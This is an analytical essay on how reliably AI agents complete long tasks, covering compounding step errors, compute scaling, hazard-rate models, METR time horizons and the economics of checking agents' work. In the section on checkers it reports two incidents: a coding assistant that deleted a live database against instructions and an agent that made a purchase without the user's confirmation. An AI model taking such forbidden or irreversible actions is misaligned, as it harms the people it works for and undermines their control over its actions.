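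Letting a model reason before it answers stopped its earlier errors from lowering its accuracy. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models, trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or it may have helped that the setup deleted their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Simpler remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled up the space available for the conversation. Taking a majority vote over many answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but this is possible only because the latest total contains everything the task needs.

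### From six steps to two thousand

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six without written reasoning, but the leading models of 2025 managed many more with it. The last column below applies the formula p^t to their results.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
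|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first model's implied accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points higher than the last model's, but it handles tasks 18 times as long. This comparison shows the compounding effect clearly. It doesn't show how much compute the extra accuracy took, because the models come from four companies and differ in training methods, data and the amount of reasoning they write, as well as in compute. The 2,176 steps are also not necessarily 2,176 chances to fail, because a list of numbers doesn't have to be added in order. Sinha and colleagues addressed this with a second task, multiplying a chain of small matrices, and reasoning again made a large difference.

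*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by Serval (2026), casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single per-step accuracy. Serval ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning on a ledger of 400 records and scored each part of its answers separately. The model made no errors in 8,000 steps on a counter that goes up by one with each record. When it had to recognise records it had seen before, its errors rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to about 11 in the second. Part of this rise occurred because records that reappear after 150 or 300 steps can only do so late in the ledger. The model did not miss more of the records that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps.

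The model's perfect counting was fragile. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. When he secretly raised the counter by 10 in an otherwise normal run, the model always went on counting from the wrong number. It corrected itself within two steps when he added a reminder of the true count before each later record, so its recovery depended on outside information. An agent that works with software often gets such information automatically, because tests pass or fail, while an agent that writes a long legal argument may get none.

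Other experiments show that greater accuracy on single steps doesn't automatically let a model finish longer tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained on single operations with models trained on chains of them. Training on chains improved performance on both, but training on single operations improved performance on chains only marginally. *LEAD* (2026) likewise finds that larger models make fewer errors per step, but that these errors still compound, and that stable performance on a long task requires splitting it into parts. The formula relates the length of task an agent can finish to its accuracy during the task, which a developer can't simply infer from a benchmark of short questions.

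### What a longer task costs in compute

Sinha and colleagues use their formula to show that task length can grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy diminish. For the length an agent finishes half the time to keep doubling from a single step, its accuracy per step has to rise from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92 and then 96. After ten doublings it is 99.93 per cent, and the next doubling adds only 0.03 points. Anyone who watched accuracy alone would think progress had stopped. Sinha and colleagues conclude that further investment in compute may be worth its cost if customers value length. But the case for investment also depends on the price of each doubling, which the calculation leaves out.

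Suppose that the error rate falls as a power of compute C, so that error = A × C^(−k). Since the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate,

length ≈ (0.69 / A) × C^k

Compounding makes task length convex in accuracy, but it doesn't change how much compute it takes to remove errors. If the error rate per step is proportional to compute raised to the power −k, task length grows in proportion to compute raised to the power k. Length is then convex in compute only if k is greater than 1, meaning that ten times the compute eliminates more than nine-tenths of the remaining errors. As an illustration, Ord used an exponent of 0.05 for loss, although loss measures token prediction rather than the completion of steps. With that exponent, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by 12 per cent, and doubling their length would take about a million times the compute, the same increase needed to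 halve the loss.

Researchers have measured something close to k. According to *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate on a set of coding problems fell as a power of compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's result from models that used as little as about a thousandth of the compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the same pattern on 12 benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. After correcting for lucky guesses, they fit accuracy Q with

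−ln(Q) = A / C^α

The left side is the same expression that appears in the formula for length. If Q is the accuracy of one step, length therefore grows as compute to the power α, even when errors are common. The fit was off by about two percentage points on average when used to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. However, α is different for each benchmark and depends on the training data.

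In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how task performance depends on pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend entirely. A forecast that assumes one value of k for all kinds of work is therefore unreliable even over a modest range of compute.

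*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more reinforcement learning models need as problems get longer. It used artificial logic puzzles with an adjustable proof depth, meaning the number of inferences in the longest chain. The number of training steps needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy grew as depth to the power 1.05 for puzzles with only "if-then" rules and 2.60 for puzzles that also had "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice the training in the simplest logic and six times in the richest. Equivalently, depth grew as training to the power 0.95 in the simplest logic and 0.38 in the richest. Both exponents are below 1, so depth grew less than proportionally with training. Depth understates the work in the richer puzzles, where a conclusion can need several premises and the proof branches, so the exponent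 for the total number of inferences could be higher.

The claim by Sinha and colleagues that larger models bring "non-diminishing" gains in task length also needs care, because they tested at most four sizes per model family and declined to fit a law. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so if a developer increases both in proportion, doubling model size quadruples compute. Task length that grew in proportion to model size would then grow only as the square root of compute.

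Historical data give a more favourable exponent when compute includes experiments as well as training runs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. The horizon was therefore roughly proportional to research compute, with an exponent of about 1, on the border between concave and convex. In their model, part of the growth in horizons comes from better algorithms found through experiments, so the exponent for training compute with algorithms held fixed must be below 1. The proportional relationship also relies on their assumption that compute alone limits the discovery of algorithms. If human researchers also contributed to the growth, the return to compute was lower.

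### The straight line to 100 per cent

Many charts show accuracy rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, including the o1 chart that Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses. Extending such a line gives a much more dramatic answer, because it reaches 100 per cent at some finite amount of compute. The error rate would then be zero, and the agent could complete tasks of any length.

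The made-up figures below compare such a line with a power law. Both start at 90 per cent accuracy and reach 93 per cent with ten times the compute.

| Compute | Accuracy, straight line | 50% length | Accuracy, power law | 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 | 90% | 7 |
| 10 | 93% | 10 | 93% | 10 |
| 100 | 96% | 17 | 95.1% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69 | 96.6% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 102% | – | 97.6% | 29 |

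At 100 units of compute, the straight line and the power law differ by less than one percentage point of accuracy, which is within the noise of many benchmarks. At 1,000 units, the straight line gives a task length more than three times that of the power law. At about 2,150 units, the straight line reaches 100 per cent accuracy and its task length becomes infinite, while the power law gives 29 steps even at 10,000 units.

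Even if accuracy follows the straight line, task length is concave in compute over most of the range. By the earlier second-derivative test, with length in place of value, it becomes convex only when the remaining error is smaller than about 0.87 times the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Here that happens at an accuracy of about 97.4 per cent, when less than a tenfold increase in compute would bring accuracy to 100 per cent. All the convexity comes from this last stretch, where there is least reason to trust the line.

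The online essay *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* assumes that single-step accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It argues that this produces much faster gains over many steps, and concludes that the compute will pay for itself. But a straight line in accuracy would eventually pass 100 per cent, which is impossible. In a reply, the commenter nostalgebraist derived the formula for task length and recommended working with the logit of accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead. The logit goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so it can keep rising in a straight line without accuracy reaching 100 per cent. If the logit rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, then as accuracy nears 100 per cent, the error rate falls as a power of compute and task length grows as a power of compute.

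*Universal scaling law* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, with a floor of 25 per cent for guessing and a ceiling estimated from the data. A ceiling below 100 per cent would severely limit the length of tasks an agent can finish. If step accuracy could never exceed 99 per cent, the 50 per cent length could never exceed 69 steps, however much compute was used. But the ceiling may come from faults in the test. Krajewski and colleagues assume that perfect accuracy is possible, but they also offer a version of their law with a lower ceiling because some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions. Such questions limit a model's score without limiting what it can do. A benchmark with 1 per cent of its answers wrong is therefore of little use for distinguishing an agent with a 50 per cent length of 69 steps from one with a length of 693.

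### What a longer task is worth

Sinha and colleagues link task length to economic value by observing that "human labor is often compensated for its time". If an agent's value is proportional to the length of task it can complete, value has the same exponent in compute as length does. Proportionality is a natural starting point for a single task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that, by definition, an unassisted person's cost is the hourly wage times the task length. Replacing a ten-hour task therefore saves ten times as much labour as replacing a one-hour task, before subtracting the cost of running the agent.

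More generally, if value grows as length to the power m, it grows as compute to the power km, and is convex in compute only if m is greater than 1/k. For the illustrative k of 0.05, m would have to exceed 20, so each doubling of length would have to multiply value by more than a million. For the puzzles of Wang and colleagues, treating depth as length, m would have to exceed 1.05 in the simplest logic and 2.6 in the richest. In these cases, compounding alone doesn't make value convex in compute. Value must also grow faster than length, and in the less favourable cases much faster.

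Several things could push m above 1. The first half of a bridge design is worth little without the second, so an employer may pay nothing for an agent that completes only part of a project. People who can complete year-long projects may also earn more per hour than people who do short tasks. And once an agent can finish long enough tasks, it might be able to take over a whole job instead of assisting with it.

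But a model's value also depends on how much work there is at each length. Suppose wages are spread evenly over doublings, so that tasks of one to two hours account for as much money as tasks of two to four. Each doubling of the task length an agent can handle then adds the same value. Value grows only as the logarithm of length, so it isn't convex in compute, however large k is. If most of the money is in tasks that take months, value could be convex for a long time and then level off. The kind of work matters too. Adding up 2,176 numbers takes a person hours, but it has almost no market value because a spreadsheet does it for free.

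Employers can also break up long tasks or have someone step in when the agent gets stuck. Suppose that an agent needs ten minutes of a person's time after every ten hours of work. The interruptions take up 1.7 per cent of the time a person would need to do the work. An agent that could go 100 hours between interruptions would save only another 1.5 per cent of that time. This calculation holds only if the agent can tell when it needs help.

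## How agents fail on long tasks in practice

The formula for task length divides a task into equal steps, which real tasks rarely have. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. He found that a very simple rule explained the results of METR's first time-horizon study fairly well: an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, again counted in skilled-human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, and a constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

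S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has an even chance of finishing one day's work, it has only a one in four chance of finishing two.

To find the horizon at another success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and take logarithms:

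t / H = ln(q) / ln(0.5)

For a success rate of 80 per cent, the ratio is 0.223 / 0.693, or 0.32, so the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. As a check, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of three tasks in a row has a 51 per cent chance of completing all three. For 99 per cent, the ratio is 0.0101 / 0.693, or about one seventieth, and each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent that finishes 27-hour tasks half the time could complete tasks of only about 23 minutes with 99 per cent success.

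A stricter success standard divides every agent's horizon by the same number, as in the formula for steps. This leaves the exponent relating task length to compute unchanged but can greatly increase the compute needed for a task of a given length. With the exponent of 0.62 implied by Ho and colleagues' fits, raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent takes about 6 times the compute, and raising it from 50 to 99 per cent takes about 900 times. METR's measured horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, and he estimated that the 99 per cent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 per cent horizon did.

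Ord's curve fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that study, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life rule predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. People did much better on long tasks than the rule predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would give 0.4 per cent. (Ord's text gives 6.25 per cent, but that comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should be squared.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may combine strong and weak testers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

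### Whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on

Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the overall length of task the agent can handle, and κ sets how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

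The result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all. For a given 50 per cent horizon, an agent with a lower κ succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on short ones. At twice the 50 per cent horizon, an agent with a κ of 0.6 succeeds 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an agent with a constant half-life. But anyone who needs 99 per cent success has to give it much shorter tasks than they could give the constant half-life agent.

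The table shows what three curves imply for an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours. The last column uses the type of curve METR fits, with the 80 per cent horizon set at a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Success required | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
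| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |

At a 99 per cent success rate, the last two columns differ by a factor of about 12. Ord, working from Hamilton's results, gives a factor of 20. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Hamilton compared the two curves for 14 models, and each fitted better for 7 of them. He estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99 per cent horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work needs that level of success. Estimates of when agents will reach it therefore depend mostly on a guess about which curve is right.

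It is also unclear whether the hazard rate falls within a task. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent then succeeds on 56 per cent of two-hour tasks and 29 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the two-hour result with a constant hazard rate would predict only 10 per cent at eight hours, so the higher actual rate could suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. But its hazard rate is constant within every task, and the eight-hour rate is higher than predicted because the agent still succeeds on many of the easy tasks, which account for nearly all its successes at that length.

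Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such a mixture can reproduce any METR-type curve whose 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. This holds even if the hazard rate rises within every task.

Repeated runs of the same task offer another way to test whether the hazard rate is constant. In Zhao's model, if the rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times out of four is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be four times shorter than the horizon for one. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In the same model, this implies that the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, which is the opposite of Hamilton's reading.

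But that inference assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on an artificial task with two openly available reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Evidently, a long task can be harder from its first step, in addition to having more steps where a model can go wrong.

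The best way to divide work among agents depends on how the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate rises, it helps to split the work into short pieces and start a fresh agent on each, but if it falls, splitting the work loses the benefit of the lower rate later in the task.

### What retries and checkers can repair

An agent in ordinary use can often notice a mistake and try again. If attempts are independent and successes can be reliably recognised, an agent that succeeds half the time will succeed within three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time. But attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half, its average is also 50 per cent, but retrying doesn't raise its success rate.

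METR's data lie somewhere in between. Zhao reports that in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. A second attempt therefore helps less than it would if runs were independent. The same consistency makes it safer to give an agent a task it has already done correctly several times.

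A second model can check an agent's work, which helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and the checker rejects 18 of the 20 failures and wrongly rejects 4 of the successes. The employer accepts 78 results, of which 76, or 97 per cent, are right. If the two models instead share a blind spot that hides 10 of the failures, and the checker catches 9 of the other 10 and still wrongly rejects 4 successes, the employer accepts 87 results, of which 87 per cent are right. A third model with the same blind spot could catch at most one of the 11 remaining failures.

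Checks also have to happen before an agent can do damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Checking only the finished work would catch either mistake too late. Retries can also increase the risk. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of doing something irreversible, the chance over three attempts is nearly 3 per cent.

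Retries and checkers also cannot supply an ability that both the agent and the checking model lack, or a standard of success where nobody has agreed on one. Unlike a program with tests, a research plan may take months to prove good or bad. Much of the disagreement about current agents is about how far their progress on work that can be checked quickly carries over to work that can't.

### Where METR's horizons stand

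METR's original study used about 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Computers could score every task, none involved working with other agents, and resource limits were lax. METR listed all three as reasons the results might not carry over to ordinary work. Reinforcement learning also needs automatic scoring, so the tasks resemble those that developers can most easily train models to do.

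In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have 50 per cent horizons of up to 27 hours, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a description of the longest tasks as taking about a working week, which overstates their length if the figure is 27 hours. At the new pace, the gap between the 50 and 99 per cent horizons in Ord's original model would close in a little under two years instead of four.

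METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did less well on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers, who scored them, found none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. METR cautions that it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on such tasks because there are only a few of them.

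METR also urges caution about the horizons themselves. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because hiring experts for days at a time to do hundreds of tasks is slow and expensive. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to the details of the analysis as models solved more of the older tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, and those of earlier models by less.

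*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how METR's results are affected by uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias, that more skilled people took on the harder tasks, and it could affect both the horizons and the doubling time.

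METR's trend in time horizons is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves, but employers mostly need the horizons, and at a higher success rate than 50 per cent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that "80 per cent success" has two meanings. It can mean that the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates. It can also mean that the model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks picked at random from that length, which is what a business needs to know if it gives an agent whatever work arrives. The second kind of horizon is about ten times shorter, because at 80 per cent a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it.

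### The same agents at work

AI companies have begun to publish how agents perform on work that their own staff assign. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's second post, in November, added detail on where its agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference.

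A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours implies an internal 50 per cent horizon of very roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the two figures may be for different models. The differences between kinds of work are at least as informative, because an average over training-run checks and inference code describes neither well. An employer who knows that agents do better on the checks can get a higher success rate than the average by delegating only those.

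In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared such data with forecasts made from METR's chart, using OpenAI's figures and those Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. For each company's model, he predicted a METR horizon from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then divided it by the horizon in the company's own data. At 80 per cent success, the predicted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons behind these ratios as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

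Naam also reports much larger ratios. He estimates that the best models of 1 September should have had an 80 per cent METR horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. But METR's figure in November was at most 27 hours at 50 per cent, and an 80 per cent horizon must be shorter than that. These ratios therefore cast more doubt on the extrapolation than on METR's measurements. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more credible because they imply METR horizons of roughly six to nine hours at 80 per cent, which is about what one would expect from a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours.

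Critics have objected that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies compared, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so outsiders cannot check whether it is far ahead. Error in the index seems too small to explain the 33-fold gap. The horizon doubles with about every five index points, so the index would have to be off by about 25 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

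Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose that 15 per cent of the requests in a company's records are impossible for any agent, because the idea was wrong or the necessary data did not exist. To succeed on 80 per cent of all requests, the agent has to succeed on 94 per cent of the possible ones. This cuts the 80 per cent horizon to about a quarter of its length if the hazard rate is constant, and to about a ninth if κ is 0.6. If more than 20 per cent of requests were impossible, there would be no 80 per cent horizon. People given the same requests would also fail at some of them, so a fair comparison needs a human success rate on the same work.

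Two other differences have the same effect. A company's records contain tasks of every difficulty, so they are closer to the random task than to the average one that METR's 80 per cent horizon roughly describes. And if OpenAI and Google measure task length by how fast staff who know the work well can do it, a job they record as 15 minutes might count as two hours or more by METR's measure, because METR's hired testers took ten times as long as its own engineers.

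These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be multiplied together, but they could plausibly account for most of Naam's factor of 33 without METR having misjudged its own tasks. The gap still matters to employers, who also have to deal with muddled requests and unusually hard cases. The growth rate may matter more for the economic question. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, value that depends on doing messy work reliably will rise more slowly than METR's headline trend. However, this record covers only four months at one company, and staff may have given agents harder tasks over that period.

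### Consistency apart from accuracy

Even on very short tasks, a model can score well on average and still be inconsistent. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and asked 18 models each question six times.

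The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Some smaller models scored far lower. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers.

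If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model with single-try accuracy of 96 to 98 per cent would answer correctly 16 times in a row only 52 to 72 per cent of the time. The actual drop, from 97 to 86 per cent, was smaller because the models' errors cluster on particular questions, much as METR's repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together. Asking again is therefore not a reliable fix when a model regularly gets a question wrong.

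The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a calibration group got it wrong. Most of the models they later tested, however, came out after the questions were collected. Four people tried each original question, and a family stayed in the final set only if at least three of them solved its original. But individual accuracy on those originals was still only 90.8 per cent, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask the same person the same question repeatedly, so the exam doesn't show whether people are more consistent than models.

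Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure agents' reliability separately from their average accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, despite large gains in capability.

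Part of that result may come from how they score consistency. If an agent completes a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both are 50 per cent accurate. This separates reliability from accuracy as intended, but an agent's score on a task also falls from 1 to 0 as it improves from never succeeding to succeeding half the time, so progress on hard tasks can look like a loss of consistency. The formula is only one part of their overall score, which also covers how agents cope with failing tools, reworded instructions and rearranged data.

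Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of that overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also requires that people can recover from failures and govern what the system does.

When delegating work to an agent, being able to predict its failures may matter most. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 per cent of tasks, but one always fails on a type of request that anyone can recognise beforehand, while the other fails at random. An employer can give the first agent nine-tenths of the work without checking it, but any result from the second agent could be wrong.

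## When it pays to hand a task to an agent, and what the reliability costs

An employer who can't tell in advance which results will be wrong has to decide whether to use an agent and, if so, whether to pay someone to check its work. Let W be the value of a finished task, a the cost of running the agent once, r the cost of a check that catches every failure, and L the loss from an uncaught failure. The agent succeeds with probability p. If a person would otherwise do the task, W is what that person would cost.

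An employer who checks gains W when the agent succeeds and pays for the run and the check every time. The expected net value is pW − a − r, which is positive when

p > (a + r) / W

This success rate is the reliability threshold. An employer who doesn't check saves r but loses L on every failure, for a net value of pW − a − (1 − p)L. Dropping the check pays when the expected loss from failures, (1 − p)L, is smaller than the cost of checking, r, or

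p > 1 − r / L

This is the autonomy threshold.

Suppose a finished task is worth $100, a run costs $5, a check costs $30 and an uncaught failure costs $1,000. Using the agent pays once it succeeds more than 35 per cent of the time, and checking its work is no longer worth the cost once it succeeds more than 97 per cent of the time.

| Success rate | Net value with a check | Net value without a check |
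|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 | −$675 |
| 50% | $15 | −$455 |
| 90% | $55 | −$15 |
| 97% | $62 | $62 |
| 99% | $64 | $84 |
| 100% | $65 | $95 |

Between 35 and 97 per cent success, checking the agent's work is the most profitable option, and each percentage point adds $1 of net value per task because one more task in every hundred gets finished. Above 97 per cent, it is more profitable not to check, and each point adds $11 because it also prevents one $1,000 loss in every hundred tasks. Unchecked work makes money from about 91 per cent, but an employer who stops checking between there and 97 per cent earns less than by continuing to check.

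*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on office work from 44 occupations, provides the data to calculate how reliable a model must be to save money. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, at a wage cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86, and running the model cost less than a dollar. If the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the model saves money when more than about 24 per cent of its attempts are good enough. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to a human expert's 12.5 per cent of the time, so using it would lose about $41 a task. At 29.1 per cent, o4-mini would save about $19, and at 39.0 per cent GPT-5 would save about $54.

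These models date from 2024 and 2025, and an attempt counted as a success only if graders rated it better than the expert's, which is a stricter standard than most employers need. But the calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. Allowing repeated attempts doesn't change the threshold, because each attempt has the same odds and the same review cost, but it makes the gains and losses larger. With unlimited attempts, an expert working alone would cost 1.63 times as much as one using GPT-5, compared with 1.18 times for a single attempt. For GPT-4o, the ratio falls from 0.90 with a single attempt to 0.53 with unlimited attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is too optimistic if METR's repeated runs are typical.

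### Why the curve bends, and where it stops

The value of each option is a straight line in p, the success rate. As p rises, an employer who always picks the best option moves from not using the agent, to using it and checking its work, to using it without checks. The highest of several straight lines is always convex, because one line can overtake another only if it is steeper. So value is convex in reliability because the employer can choose, whatever the market or the technology. If a law required a check on every result, value would rise in a single straight line from 35 per cent success to 100.

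However, the net value of a task can never exceed W − a, which is $95 in the example. At 97 per cent success the employer already gets $62, about two-thirds of that maximum. Once an agent is close to perfect at a task, further growth in value has to come from new tasks, including work that wasn't worth doing when only people could do it.

Value also looks different when plotted against compute. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, with the exponent of 0.62 implied by Ho and colleagues' fits, each halving of the error rate takes about three times as much compute. The table shows the same task over seven halvings.

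| Error rate | Net value | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | $17.00 | – |
| 24% | $41.00 | $24.00 |
| 12% | $53.00 | $12.00 |
| 6% | $59.00 | $6.00 |
| 3% | $62.00 | $3.00 |
| 1.5% | $78.50 | $16.50 |
| 0.75% | $86.75 | $8.25 |
| 0.375% | $90.88 | $4.13 |

Each halving of the error rate adds half as much value as the last, except for the one that crosses the autonomy threshold. For a single task, value is therefore concave in compute apart from an upward bend at each threshold. A developer that stopped at an error rate of 3 per cent because the last halving had added only $3 would miss a gain of $16.50 from the next one. The gains would start shrinking again with the halving after that.

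The two thresholds are also far apart in task length. If an agent has a constant half-life and all costs grow in proportion to task length, delegating with checking pays for tasks up to 1.5 times the agent's 50 per cent horizon. Delegating without checking is best only for tasks shorter than about a twenty-third of that horizon. For a 27-hour horizon, the limits are about 41 hours with checking and 71 minutes without. Horizons would have to double about five times before the employer could stop checking the longest tasks that are now worth delegating, which would take about a year and a half at METR's latest pace.

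### From drafting text to moving money

The thresholds vary greatly by kind of work. The figures below are made up, with W still at $100 and a at $5. The last column gives the extra net value per task as the agent improves from the autonomy threshold to perfection.

| Work | Check (r) | Uncaught failure (L) | Reliability threshold | Autonomy threshold | Gain beyond autonomy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
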